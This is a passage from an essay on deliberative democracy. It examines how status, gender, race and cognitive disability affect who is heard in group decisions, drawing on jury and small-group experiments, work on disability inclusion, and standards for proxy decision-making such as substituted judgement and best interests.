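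Sanders made a related complaint in *Against Deliberation* (1997), which Levine, who teaches civic studies, quotes. Sanders writes that deliberation is a request for talk that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem", and that it implicitly excludes talk that is impassioned, extreme or the product of particular interests. She preferred testimony, in which people tell others in their own words how things look to them, without first having to find common ground. Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource* also questions the view that deliberating citizens must leave aside their parochial concerns and look for what they share.

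Deliberative democrats have largely conceded this point. Chambers says it was a mistake to equate having good reasons with any one style of speaking, and she credits Young with changing the theory dramatically. They can concede this and keep the ideal, because Habermas's rules already let people express desires and needs. But a group that accepts every kind of expression still has to distinguish a moving story from a misleading one. Young herself asks people to listen to all speech that aims at cooperation and at solving collective problems, which brings back part of the standard that Sanders rejected. Storytelling is also a skill, and the accountant may outdo the mother at that too if he has a good story about his late wife's swimming.

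Levine has a different reply. He grants that privileged people are often good at giving reasons, or can hire lawyers to do it for them, and he and Rose Marie Nierras found that many activists from the Global South felt these concerns acutely. But he argues that privilege also frees people from having to give reasons, as with Donald Trump, and he points to a long tradition of ordinary people demanding reasons from rulers who would prefer not to give any. Similarly, care home staff who have to explain why they carried the scales over to Matthew after he had said no are easier to challenge than staff who don't. However, somebody has to demand the explanation, and Matthew could not easily do it himself.

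### Status in a room of equals

Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, criticised Habermas's account of the eighteenth-century public sphere, in which private citizens were supposed to set aside differences of rank and talk as if they were equals. She argued that setting these differences aside does not remove them. The manners that such discussions required were themselves a mark of status, and pretending not to notice this helps the people who already have those manners.

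Fraser therefore thought that subordinate groups needed their own places to talk. Critical Legal Thinking's *Nancy Fraser* (2016) says she defined these "subaltern counterpublics" as arenas, parallel to the official ones, where members of such groups develop their own interpretations of "their identities, interests, and needs". Her main example was American feminists, who used their journals, bookshops and meetings to develop terms such as "sexual harassment" and bring them into wider debate. Before that term existed, a woman could complain about her boss, but it was harder for her to show that women in general faced the same treatment. According to *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017), deliberative democrats have since adopted Fraser's idea of plural publics and her attention to inequality within discussions.

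Cohen answers that unequal power makes the ideal hard to apply but does not count against the ideal itself. In Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he agrees that gross inequalities of power undermine any confidence that reasoning will prevail, and he asks for background conditions such as free expression and association. He also wants to limit people's ability to walk away. A firm that can move its investment elsewhere at almost no cost is unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoned discussion with its workers about labour standards, because its disagreement point, the outcome it gets if talks fail, is too good.

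This is a fair defence of the ideal, since critics who complain that a discussion was unequal are relying on it, but it is less helpful to someone who has to run a meeting. Sanders worried that good deliberation depends on a background of equality that deliberation cannot create, so institutions that imitate the ideal before that background exists may do harm. One response is to stop imitating it. *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* treats ideal deliberation as a plausible device for reaching correct answers, and a real meeting can aim at those answers by other means. In an ideal discussion, everyone speaks for as long as they have something to say. When two people do most of the talking, a two-minute limit departs from the ideal but may lead to a decision closer to the one an ideal discussion would have produced.

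In *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, Fung (2005) calls deliberation a revolutionary ideal because it would require fundamental changes in political institutions and in the distribution of resources. Until those changes come, he argues, its supporters may use pressure such as protest, provided they have tried persuasion first and keep the pressure in proportion to how far their opponents refuse to deliberate.

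### Who talks in a group of five

Researchers can measure whether people of lower status speak less. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five at two sites, a small town on the American east coast and a city in the Mountain West. They randomly varied the number of women in a group, from none to five, and rolled dice to decide whether the group would vote by majority or unanimity. The participants knew they would later earn money at a task, but not what the task was. They had to discuss and choose the most just way to redistribute the earnings, for example by letting everyone keep what they earned, guaranteeing a minimum or sharing everything equally. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. Each person had a separate audio track, so the researchers could measure how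 many seconds each person spoke.

An equal share for each member would be 20% of the talk. The average shares in the mixed groups were as follows.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
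| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In groups with four men, a lone woman spoke much less than her share under majority rule but close to her share under unanimity. When the men can outvote her, they don't need to find out what she thinks, and she may see little point in telling them. Under unanimity she can block the decision, so the others have a reason to draw her out. Karpowitz and colleagues think unanimity works largely by creating an expectation that everyone should be heard.

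Unanimity protects whoever is in the minority, so it did not help women who outnumbered the men. Under unanimity, women's share stayed between 17.3% and 17.9% however many women there were, but the men's share rose from 20.5% to 28.9% as they became fewer. Under majority rule, a man alone with four women took only 18.3%. The researchers could not detect a difference in how much unanimity boosted lone women and lone men. But the women started well below equality and the men started close to it, so a similar boost brought the women nearly level and put the men far ahead. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that an outnumbered woman may take unanimity as a request to contribute something, while an outnumbered man may take it as a request to contribute as much as he can.

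Groups with three women under majority rule do not fit the overall pattern, because women were the majority but the men still spoke far more. The researchers say that women may need a larger majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that the result may be noise. Noise is quite possible because each mixed condition had only six to ten groups, so the overall pattern deserves more trust than any single result. The researchers recruited only non-Hispanic white people, to avoid mixing the effects of race with those of gender.

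After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group, and members who had talked more received more of these votes. No lone woman under majority rule came top. Where women were in the minority, a woman came top in 13% of the majority-rule groups and 25% of the unanimous ones. Where women were in the majority, the figures were 73% and 53%. A group with more women has more women who could win, so if sex made no difference, and leaving ties aside, a woman would have come top in roughly 28% of the groups where women were in the minority and 70% of those where they were in the majority. Women therefore had about their proportional share of influence when they were a minority under unanimous rule or a majority under majority rule, and clearly less in the other two cases.

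Karpowitz and colleagues found that members who initially shared their group's majority preference did not speak significantly less than others. This does not support the argument a defender of deliberation could make, that silence is often harmless because people need not repeat a point someone else has made. Women also talked longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority, while men showed no such increase in all-male groups. This pattern supports Fraser's case for separate places to talk.

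The way others responded is part of the explanation. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, studied interruptions, which can be hostile or supportive. In majority-rule groups with few women, the women received a high proportion of hostile interruptions, and both they and others then saw them as less influential. Mendelberg and colleagues quote a doctor who served on charitable committees and felt that no one heard her comments or agreed with them. "And then I clam up," she said. They also cite a study of witnesses at David Souter's Supreme Court nomination hearings, held before an all-male Senate committee. Female witnesses interrupted the senators once for every three interruptions they received, while male witnesses interrupted about as often as they were interrupted. People who get no response tend to stop talking, so it is hard to separate speaking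 less from having one's points taken up less.

### Six jurors and a price

Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, found a racial gap in groups that already had a unanimity rule. Such a rule may therefore not be all a small minority needs, although the results for lone women might suggest that it is.

They used recordings that other researchers had made from 1999 to 2001 for a study of damages awards. People eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, received $35 to sit on randomly assigned mock juries of six. Each jury considered one of 15 cases, adapted from real ones, in which a company had already lost and only the punitive damages remained to be decided. In one case a baldness cure had damaged a man's skin, and in another a child had gone to hospital after swallowing allergy medicine. The jurors privately recorded the punishment they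 wanted, either in dollars or on a scale from zero to eight. They then chose a foreperson and had up to 30 minutes to reach a unanimous decision.

Because the jurors had recorded their preferences beforehand, Elder and colleagues could compare what people wanted with what they said. They had transcripts of 407 juries and could match most of the speech to individuals in 147 of them, 767 people in all. About 86% of the participants were white, so they combined Hispanic, Black and other participants into one group, people of colour. This group, which had less social status, privately wanted about $2 million more in damages than white participants did. That difference was larger than any the researchers found for gender, age, education or income.

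White jurors spoke roughly 141 more words than jurors of colour, which the researchers describe as 39% above an even share of a typical discussion. They also spoke earlier, and their last turn came about four turns closer to the end. They stated their own preferred punishment more often, but this may be because they mentioned possible punishments of every kind more often. After adjusting for that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Across all 407 juries, the average juror's preference came up five times, and a white juror's came up nearly one more time than that of a juror of colour.

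Differences in preferences did not explain the gap in speech. The results were also similar when the researchers controlled for education and income, so schooling alone probably does not explain the gap. The gap was about the same on juries with two people of colour as on juries with one. Only ten juries had three or more, which is too few to show what happens when people of colour form the majority. The foreperson role explained part of the gap, because forepersons talked a lot and juries chose 18% of white participants for the role but only 7% of participants of colour.

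Elder and colleagues measured uptake by counting how often the other jurors mentioned a person's preferred punishment. They found no racial difference on average, but they did find one among jurors who disagreed with their group. The other jurors discussed a white juror's preference fairly often however far it was from the group's median, but they discussed an unusual preference less when it came from a juror of colour. The researchers had predicted a racial gap among dissenters but had not planned this exact analysis, so the finding is somewhat less secure than the results on speech. If it is right, jurors of colour got the least attention when they had something to say that the group would not otherwise have considered.

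In the transcripts, white jurors also used more legal and analytical terms, including phrases from the case materials such as "reckless disregard". Jurors of colour used more words about harm and fairness. "Suffer", for instance, was at the 42nd percentile of the words they used and at the 19th for white jurors. Young might have expected this difference in style, but it was modest, and both groups discussed much the same topics. Elder and colleagues did not test whether the legal vocabulary itself earned a speaker more attention. Both experiments compare groups that differ in social status, so they support the claim that people with less status speak less. It remains a conjecture that they speak less because they lack the preferred style.

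The juries also don't show that unanimity is useless to people of colour, because all of them used the rule and there is no majority-rule group to compare them with. Elder and colleagues think the gap is probably worse in less favourable settings. The recordings are about 25 years old, but the researchers argue that they are still informative. They cite a study of interviews with Black Americans, which found that respondents in the 2010s were as sensitive to the interviewer's race as those interviewed decades earlier.

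### From talk to decisions

Among juries that used the zero-to-eight scale, about 60% settled on the number they had mentioned most, and about 80% came within one point of it. This is probably partly because a jury that is about to agree on six will say "six" a lot. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, which Elder and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence. It found that jurors of colour who disagreed with their group moved its decision much less than dissenting white jurors did, even when they held the same preference. A jury's racial composition modestly changed its members' private opinions but had no effect on its award, even though jurors of colour wanted higher damages on average.

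Sanders relied heavily on juries, which she took to be typical of deliberation, and concluded that prejudice is too "sneaky, invisible, and pernicious" for good arguments to counter. Poama (2020), in *Waiving jury deliberation*, thinks this is too pessimistic. His review finds that discussion made some mock juries better at disregarding inadmissible evidence, though in other studies it worked only when that evidence came from the prosecution. Discussion reduced the influence of a defendant's looks in some experiments and increased it in another. In one study juries accurately remembered 93% of the trial testimony, compared with 59% for individual jurors. A later study found an improvement of only 1% for central information, and the researchers suspected that the confident people who tended to control the discussion were not always the most accurate. Poama concludes that defendants should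 be free to waive deliberation and have the jurors vote separately.

These studies are mostly about accuracy, but the critics are also concerned with values. A jury may remember every fact about the allergy medicine and still let its most fluent members decide how many millions a child's suffering is worth. Poama adds that legislatures, unlike juries, can correct bad decisions by deliberating again. The residents of Ruth's home can also reconsider the Thursday plan next month, but the same people will probably do most of the talking.

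The critics also need to compare deliberation with what would replace it. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) point out that elections and referendums depend on mobilising millions of people amid advertising, social media and attempts to manipulate opinion. Money and skill with words matter there too. Ballots do count quiet and loud voters equally, which is an advantage of ending a discussion with a secret vote, but that vote comes too late for anyone whose preferred option was never discussed.

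### Who turns up

In these experiments the researchers decided who sat in each group, but most public meetings are open to anyone, and many people stay away. Elder and colleagues report a study by Einstein, Glick and Palmer of planning and zoning board meetings in Massachusetts. White people made up 80% of the adults in the places studied and 95% of those who commented, so white adults were nearly five times as likely to comment as other adults. The gap persisted in more diverse places, and commenters also tended to have other signs of status, such as owning a home. A hearing on new flats attracts people who already own a house nearby, while the people who would eventually live in the flats may not know they have an interest in it.

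Citizens' assemblies, which bring together ordinary people to discuss a public question and make recommendations, try to correct this by choosing members by lot. The organisers typically send invitations to thousands of randomly selected households. Only a small percentage volunteer, and they tend to be better educated and more interested in politics than those who don't. The organisers therefore select members from the volunteers by a second lot, using quotas to match the population in age, sex, region and education, and sometimes in opinions on the topic. Many assemblies also pay their members and cover travel or childcare. In deliberative polls, which Fishkin developed, the organisers survey a random sample before inviting the respondents to a discussion, so they can compare the people who attend with those who stay at home.

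Quotas can only correct for characteristics that the organisers measure. Imagine that the organisers write to 5,000 people without a university degree, of whom 1,000 are comfortable speaking in front of strangers and 4,000 are not. If 10% of the comfortable speakers volunteer and 1% of the others do, the organisers have 100 comfortable speakers and 40 others to choose from. They can fill their quota of people without degrees, but about 71% of these members will be comfortable speakers, compared with 20% of the people they are supposed to resemble. The organisers could ask about confidence and set a quota for that too, but someone who dislikes public speaking and volunteers anyway is probably not typical of the 99 in every 100 who didn't.

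If one of these letters came to Ruth, somebody else would have to open it and decide whether she was volunteering.

### Participants who could all speak

Everyone in the two experiments could talk, fill in a questionnaire and vote. The researchers measured differences among them of a few percentage points in talking time, or of 141 words. Unanimity helped lone women because it led them to say more. It cannot help in this way someone who cannot speak at all, such as Ruth, whose share of the talk would be zero under either rule.

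Each juror in the jury study had recorded a preference in advance, so Elder and colleagues could tell that some jurors' preferences received less discussion. Nobody has that information about Ruth. A full transcript of the monthly meeting could show that nobody had mentioned swimming, but not whether Ruth wanted to go.

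## Taking part without speech or argument

Deliberative democrats want a discussion to include everyone it affects, and participants to give reasons that the others can understand. A discussion cannot meet both demands if it affects someone who cannot give such reasons. Habermas noticed this conflict early. *Disability and deliberative democracy* (Raisio, Valkama and Peltola, 2014) repeats his example of psychotic speech, which makes sense only to the speaker, however patiently others listen.

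The political theorist Stacy Clifford describes two defenses that theorists have given for putting intelligibility first. Some say that people with severe cognitive disabilities are too few to affect the legitimacy of the outcome, and others say that guardians or experts can represent them. The first defense is weak, because legitimacy was supposed to depend on justifying a decision to each person who has to live with it. A guardian may speak well for Ruth, but Ruth herself has still taken no part. Clifford and several later writers think she could, if the other participants changed their idea of what taking part involves. They go further than Young, whose greetings and stories still mostly require language.

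### Presence and joint claims

In *Disabling Democracy* (2009), Clifford argues that deliberation is a bodily process as well as a verbal one, and that mutual dependence ties participants together whether or not they can exchange reasons. Her later work proposes that meetings count a disabled person's physical presence as a contribution, because it can start new conversations just as an argument can. It also proposes letting people make claims jointly, so that the disabled person supplies sounds, gestures and reactions, and a companion helps turn them into something the others can follow.

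*Disabilities, Epistemic Injustice, and Deliberative Democracy* (Cerovac and Lekić Barunčić, 2024) describes Clifford's example of Charlie, whose presence in the room conveys needs that neither his mother nor her supporters could fully express without him. The paper also recounts a dinner from Clifford's 2015 book, at which she and Charles, a self-advocate who was hard to hear and understand, managed to communicate through improvised signs, smiles, raised eyebrows and belly-patting.

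Dom could make joint claims with anyone who knew his signs, and he could shake his head if that person got him wrong. Ruth can't correct her companion. If he says "Ruth wants the pool", the claim is partly hers only if he would have said something else had she behaved differently in the water. If he would have asked for the pool anyway, he is stating his own preference, and he may not realise it. In facilitated communication, many helpers who guided a disabled person's hand at a keyboard didn't realise that the messages were their own.

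### A son at the pool hearing

We can apply the same test to presence. Suppose the mother at the town council's hearing on the warm-water session brings her adult son. He flinches when someone moves his hip and settles when his sister sits beside him, but he has no view on subsidies and doesn't know what the hearing is about.

His presence may well change the discussion. The retired accountant might find it harder to talk about the cost per swimmer while looking at one of the swimmers, and a councillor might ask how the young man gets into the water. But if he hated the water, he would sit in the council chamber the same way, and the councillors would feel just as inclined to keep the session open. So his presence changes how other people argue without showing them what he wants from the pool. They can see some of his preferences, such as wanting his sister near him, but the council isn't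 deciding about those.

The son's reactions at the poolside would depend on whether he liked the water, so a council could send someone there on a Thursday to learn his preferences. Ruth's home could learn more by taking residents to the pool for four weeks and the park for four, with two members of staff separately noting how she reacts. If the residents then chose between the two plans partly from those notes, Ruth would have some say, because her behaviour could change the outcome. Such a trial would not produce a judgement from Ruth or the son on whether a town should spend its money on a pool or a library.

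Clifford could fairly reply that changing how others argue is valuable in itself, since councillors easily forget a man they have never seen. His presence makes them more likely to consider his interests. But he can't consent to the risks of attending. A long meeting in a noisy room may distress him, and some of the people watching may feel only pity.

### A joint effort

The philosopher Thomas Schramme objects to using disabled people as a source of information for other people's deliberations. *Capable deliberators* (Schramme, 2021) proposes a "joint effort model", based on what a group can do together rather than on a list of abilities that every participant must have. He builds on Hélène Landemore's argument that a large group of ordinary people who think differently can reach better answers than a small group of clever people who think alike. He argues that people with what he calls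 "minority minds" add to this diversity, so the group should presume that they can deliberate.

Cerovac and Lekić Barunčić explain that part of their contribution comes from not knowing or not sharing others' assumptions about what is normal or how people should behave or reason. Alec might ask why all six residents have to go on the same outing, which everyone else may have stopped wondering about years ago. The other participants have to recognise that his question is a proposal. Schramme's model suits Alec well, as it does many people with schizophrenia, whose symptoms often come and go.

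The model gives a much weaker reason to include the son in the hearing. Diversity improves a group's answers by bringing in ideas and objections, and he has none about the subsidy, however different his mind is from the accountant's. iDEM's *Policy Brief Report* (2025), from a European Union project on accessible public forums, summarises Schramme's minimum requirement as not acting in an anti-deliberative way. The son meets it, but so would someone who slept through the hearing. Schramme allows that some debates, such as one about a country's tax rate, may need a stricter standard.

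### Deliberators and informants

Cerovac and Lekić Barunčić want a stricter standard, at least for formal decisions. They argue that people talk before voting to correct their views, and that this works only if they are "reason-responsive", meaning able to assess what others contribute and change their minds. They use the parable of blind people who each touch one part of an elephant. Pooling their reports helps only if the person holding the tail can give up the idea that it is a rope. Likewise, in the film *Twelve Angry Men*, one juror gradually persuades the other eleven, which he could not have done if they had been unable to respond to reasons.

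They therefore divide the work between informants and deliberators. Informants contribute early, while the group is gathering information, and even a grunt can count as a contribution. Deliberators interpret this information, weigh it and decide. Alec would probably be a deliberator, and so might Dom, if someone could interpret his signs. Ruth and the woman with advanced dementia would be informants, but guardians and advocates could still argue for them during deliberation.

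Schramme regards the general exclusion of people with mental disabilities as an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a knower. A typical case is disbelieving a witness because of her accent. Cerovac and Lekić Barunčić accept that it is unjust to exclude someone who could weigh reasons presented in a suitable form, or to ignore what informants reveal. They deny that it is unjust to exclude a person who cannot weigh reasons from the final stage. They also cite Dohmen's point that Fricker's account may not cover severely disabled people who cannot communicate information. If so, the council might not wrong the son as a knower by ignoring him, though it could still wrong him by disregarding his pain.

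Their argument shows that discussion is useless when nobody can change their mind, but not that one such person makes it useless for everyone else. A juror who couldn't respond to reasons would have prevented the unanimous verdict in *Twelve Angry Men*, but in a majority vote among six residents, the other five can still learn from one another. The standard also concerns capacity, so the accountant meets it even if he has never changed his mind about anything. Even if people are assessed case by case, as Cerovac and Lekić Barunčić insist, a chair who doesn't know Dom's signs could easily mistake him for an informant.

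Informants also have no guaranteed say in the decision. The deliberators are supposed to serve the informants' well-being, but they decide what that requires. Baccarini and Šušnjar, in *Democracy, Ageing, Disability*, agree that the presence and expressions of people with severe cognitive disabilities are sources of knowledge, but hold that fairness also requires them to take part in the decision, with guardians who can express their will. This works best when the person has a will on the matter. A guardian can report that the son enjoys company, but on the subsidy she would have to supply the opinion herself, as would anyone casting a surrogate vote for him.

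### Other rooms

*Disabled Lives in Deliberative Systems* (Afsahi 2020) starts from the idea that no single meeting has to do everything. Political theorists increasingly study deliberation as a system of connected places, such as parliaments, protests, clubs and campaigns, in which one part can make up for another's failings. Afsahi thinks such a system helps people with cognitive disabilities in three ways. It can use forms of expression that would count as disruptive in a formal debate. It can include enclaves, which are separate places to talk, much like Fraser's counterpublics. It can also have "discursive representatives", who speak for a way of seeing an issue.

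Alec and Victor might do well in an enclave of three or four friends, where a quiet voice can be heard and nobody is hurrying through an agenda. Someone then has to take their conclusions to the council, and may not convey them fully. Raisio and colleagues mention another risk, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called group polarisation. People who lean the same way tend to move further in that direction when they talk only to each other.

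Enclaves don't help Ruth, so she depends on the discursive representatives. According to iDEM's summary, these representatives should convey interests and experiences as well as opinions, and some should have experienced cognitive disability. They would only partly match any particular person. A representative of people who need warm water could speak for the son at the hearing, but would speak just as confidently for another man with the same condition who hated getting wet. Afsahi accepts that theory alone cannot remove the conflict between deliberation and cognitive disability.

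### A citizens' jury in Finland

In the summer of 2011, a Finnish national programme on disability services tried an enclave of this kind. It organised a citizens' jury, a small panel that questions experts and makes recommendations, for people with disabilities or long-term illnesses in two western regions. Twenty-two people applied, and the organisers chose ten to represent different areas and impairments. Three of the ten did not take part and two substitutes joined, leaving nine jurors. They met for three days, questioned five expert witnesses and presented a declaration at a press conference. Raisio and colleagues interviewed all nine afterwards.

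The organisers asked the jurors in advance what they needed and provided assistants, interpreters and accessible rooms. The jurors reported that they could voice their opinions in the small groups and that others listened. Five clearly mentioned greater empathy as a result. One man admitted he had found another juror's impaired speech hard to follow. He told himself that she had as much right to be heard as he did, and made himself concentrate on her words. This took no technology, and Dom needs the same effort from the people around him.

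One juror found the moderator intimidating, and the researchers suspect that sign-language interpretation had lost some of the moderator's tone. A juror with a visual impairment struggled to remember who was who. Another complained that people who looked "more disabled" had more say than those whose disability was not visible, which suggests that presence can favour some disabled people over others.

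Only two applicants had an intellectual disability. The organisers chose both, but neither took part. Seven of the nine jurors had already been active or very active in public life. The jury therefore shows that careful preparation can help people with physical, sensory and some mental disabilities to deliberate, but it provides no evidence about people like Ruth. It had no comparison group, and its results are mostly the participants' own impressions. It had some practical effect, including a successful proposal in one municipality for more transparent government and accessibility checks in the region's parishes. Raisio and colleagues suggest that organisers might begin with forums solely for people with intellectual disabilities.

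### Easier words

The iDEM project concentrates on language. ActionAid, one of its partners, says the project runs from January 2024 to December 2026 and expects it to benefit 100 people directly. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, describes work up to March 2025. By then, the researchers had identified 14 barriers that people meet before, during and after a public discussion, and had built software that simplifies text in Catalan, Spanish, Italian and English. They had also planned three trials and fully designed the first.

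The project's policy brief recommends short sections, frequent summaries, extra time, discreet assistants and voting with coloured cards. It warns against the discourse quality index, the usual measure of a debate's quality, because the index counts speech and takes little account of whether anyone engages with what is said. The brief prefers Young's idea of uptake. By its standard, a suggestion has uptake if it appears in the final proposal, or if other participants or someone in authority acknowledge it. Acknowledgement is a weak test, since a chair could meet it by smiling and thanking Ruth for coming.

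Another iDEM report finds that random selection often fails to reach marginalised groups, and recommends working with community organisations those groups trust. The first of four planned test sites was Las Rozas, near Madrid, and iDEM has published the residents' proposals as *Recomendaciones vecinales de Las Rozas de Madrid*. The publications listed in CORDIS's *Innovative and Inclusive Democratic Spaces for Deliberation and Participation* are mostly about language technology, and none evaluates a trial, so they can't show whether simpler text changes what people say in a forum or what the forum decides.

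There is better evidence that simpler text helps people understand. The Spanish disability organisation Plena inclusión (2019) tested 447 people with intellectual disabilities and 131 university students. Each read five texts of varying difficulty and tried to answer about 20 questions on each. According to the Spanish disability news site Tododisca, the study concluded that 70% of people with intellectual or developmental disabilities can understand easy-to-read text, while the other 30% need something else. The figure for everyone with such a disability is probably lower, because people without language could hardly have taken the test.

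### Devices

Communication aids help people who have something to say but no usable way to say it. Someone who cannot speak might point to pictures on a board, or select words on a screen by looking at them and have a synthetic voice read them out. Such aids can also help, for a while, people who have lost some words to dementia or a stroke but can still recognise pictures. But a helper usually chooses the pictures, and a resident whose board shows only the pool, the park and the cinema cannot use it to ask to stay at home.

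Brain–computer interfaces can work without movement. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) implanted electrodes in a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of motor neurone disease. Because he still knew exactly which words he wanted, a computer could turn his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with more than 97% of the words correct.

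Doctors can also fail to notice that a patient understands language at all. Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres in several countries. They gave the patients spoken instructions, such as to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for matching brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed matching brain activity.

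This was a convenience sample from specialist centres, so the rate among all unresponsive patients may be different. The test also missed most of the patients who could visibly follow commands. Only 43 of those 112 (38%) passed, so failing it is poor evidence that a patient is unaware. For a family meeting about such a patient's care, the findings are a strong reason not to treat silence as the absence of a view. But answering a question takes much more than following an instruction for a few minutes, and only a few patients have been able to answer questions with a scanner. Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, asked one man to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking around a familiar place for the other. He correctly answered five of six questions about his life, and the scan gave no clear answer to the sixth.

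### What a yes or no can carry

One reliable yes-or-no answer can distinguish between two possibilities, so *n* answers can distinguish among 2ⁿ. Three answers are enough to pick one outing from a list of eight, if each answer halves the list. Ranking five outings takes up to seven answers, because there are 120 possible rankings and six answers can distinguish among only 64.

If each answer is right 80% of the time, all three answers needed to choose among the eight outings will be right only 51% of the time (0.8³). Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the reliability of each result to about 90% and of the final choice to 72%, but requires nine answers. Repetition works only if the mistakes are independent, so it doesn't help with someone who says yes to everything, although asking the question the other way round may reveal this.

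A person answering yes or no also depends on whoever writes the questions. She can choose the pool over the park, but she can't propose the beach, explain that the changing room is the only thing she dislikes about the pool, or object that the question is silly. Further questions can uncover some of this if the questioner thinks to ask them. Spelling removes the limit. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any letter, so a person with patience and a good memory for words can say anything, although "beach" would take 25 answers.

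All of this assumes that the person understands the question, and nobody knows whether Ruth does. Staff can offer her a choice without words by holding out two objects, one for each outing, and seeing which she reaches for. They should then swap the objects over and try again, in case she always reaches to the same side. They should also choose the objects carefully, because she will probably pull away from her swimming costume if they use it to stand for the pool.

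## What a proxy or advocate is supposed to be faithful to

If Ruth reaches for neither object, someone else has to choose where she spends Thursday afternoon, and that person is acting as her proxy. Proxies also agree to operations, sell houses and speak at hearings. Ruth's proxy might aim at what Ruth would choose, what is good for her, or what her behaviour seems to express, and these aims can lead to different choices.

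### Four standards

The simplest standard is to do what the person said. People who expect to lose the ability to decide can leave an advance directive, which may appoint a proxy, give instructions about treatment, or both. If there are no instructions, a proxy can use substituted judgement, which means working out what the person would have chosen if still able to choose. The third standard is best interests, which means doing what is good for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, describes how lawyers usually rank these standards: instructions first, then substituted judgement, then best interests, which is for people whose wishes nobody knows or who have never been able to decide.

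The ranking rests on respect for autonomy. Doctors must accept a competent patient's refusal even when it is bad for him, and on this view they should not gain the power to overrule him just because he has lost competence. Courts that apply the best interests standard have traditionally asked what a reasonable person would want and looked at general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. Jaworska points out that the standard can be much more individual, since what is good for people depends largely on what they care about.

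The fourth standard comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which guarantees equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguishes legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. The committee holds that everyone has full legal capacity, however limited their mental capacity. It wants states to provide supported decision-making, which means helping a person form, express and carry out a decision that remains their own. If nobody can determine an adult's will and preferences after significant efforts, the committee says decisions must be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests.

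The committee also wants states to abolish guardianship and every other form of substitute decision-making. It originally defined these systems by three features: the law removes a person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint the proxy, and the proxy acts on the person's objective best interests. In a correction, the United Nations (2018) changed the "and" joining these features to "or", which made the definition much wider. Suppose a court takes away a man's right to sign contracts but orders his guardian to follow the man's own wishes. The corrected definition covers this arrangement, but the original did not, because the third feature is missing.

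Many people share the committee's aim. Barclay (2024) writes in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* that people who work on disability policy widely condemn surrogate decision-making as a human rights violation and indefensible paternalism. States have been slower to act. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that the committee was still telling countries, including North Korea, to abolish guardianship in 2025.

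### A man who once refused antibiotics

Leonard is an imaginary retired surveyor. Soon after his Alzheimer's diagnosis, he signed a statement refusing antibiotics for pneumonia if he could no longer recognise his children. Eight years later, he calls his daughter by his late sister's name. He hums along with the radio, waters the tomatoes every morning and seems content. Now he has pneumonia. Antibiotics would probably cure it, and without them he will probably die.

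If his daughter follows his instructions, she refuses the antibiotics. She first has to decide whether the instructions apply, because he brightens when she comes in and so may still recognise her in some way. She also may not be legally bound by them. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal is no longer valid if the patient has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. Lawyers have disagreed about whether this includes things a patient does after losing capacity.

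Under substituted judgement, the answer depends on why Leonard signed. Suppose he had watched his brother die of dementia, terrified and fighting the nurses, and wanted to avoid the same end. If someone could have shown him a film of his mornings with the tomatoes, he might have torn up the statement. But if he thought it degrading to need other people to wash and feed him, however pleasant his life was, he would have been surer of his decision after seeing the film.

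As best interests are usually understood, he should have the antibiotics, because he is comfortable and enjoys his days. His daughter has a harder choice if she thinks his interests include what he cared about for most of his life.

The UN committee's standard is hard to apply here because Leonard has expressed himself at two different times. The committee writes that people should be able to plan ahead, and that others should follow those plans when the person may not be able to communicate. It also writes that others must respect people's autonomy at all times, including in a crisis. Leonard's will, as he wrote it down, was to refuse antibiotics, but his preferences, as far as anyone can see, are for more mornings like the last one. The committee gives no rule for choosing between the two.

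| Standard | If he feared distress | If he thought dependence degrading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated instructions | No antibiotics | No antibiotics |
| Substituted judgement | Antibiotics | No antibiotics |
| Best interests, counting comfort and enjoyment | Antibiotics | Antibiotics |
| Best interests, counting lifelong values as well | Antibiotics | Depends on how much those values still matter |
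| Best interpretation of will and preferences | Antibiotics | Depends on whether his earlier will or his present preferences prevail |

### Earlier values and present wishes

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about the table's two unsettled cases since the 1980s. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built his account around Margo, a real woman with advanced dementia. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts how a medical student got to know her and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had once signed an instruction to withhold everything except palliative care if she developed dementia. He concludes in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that her carers should follow it.

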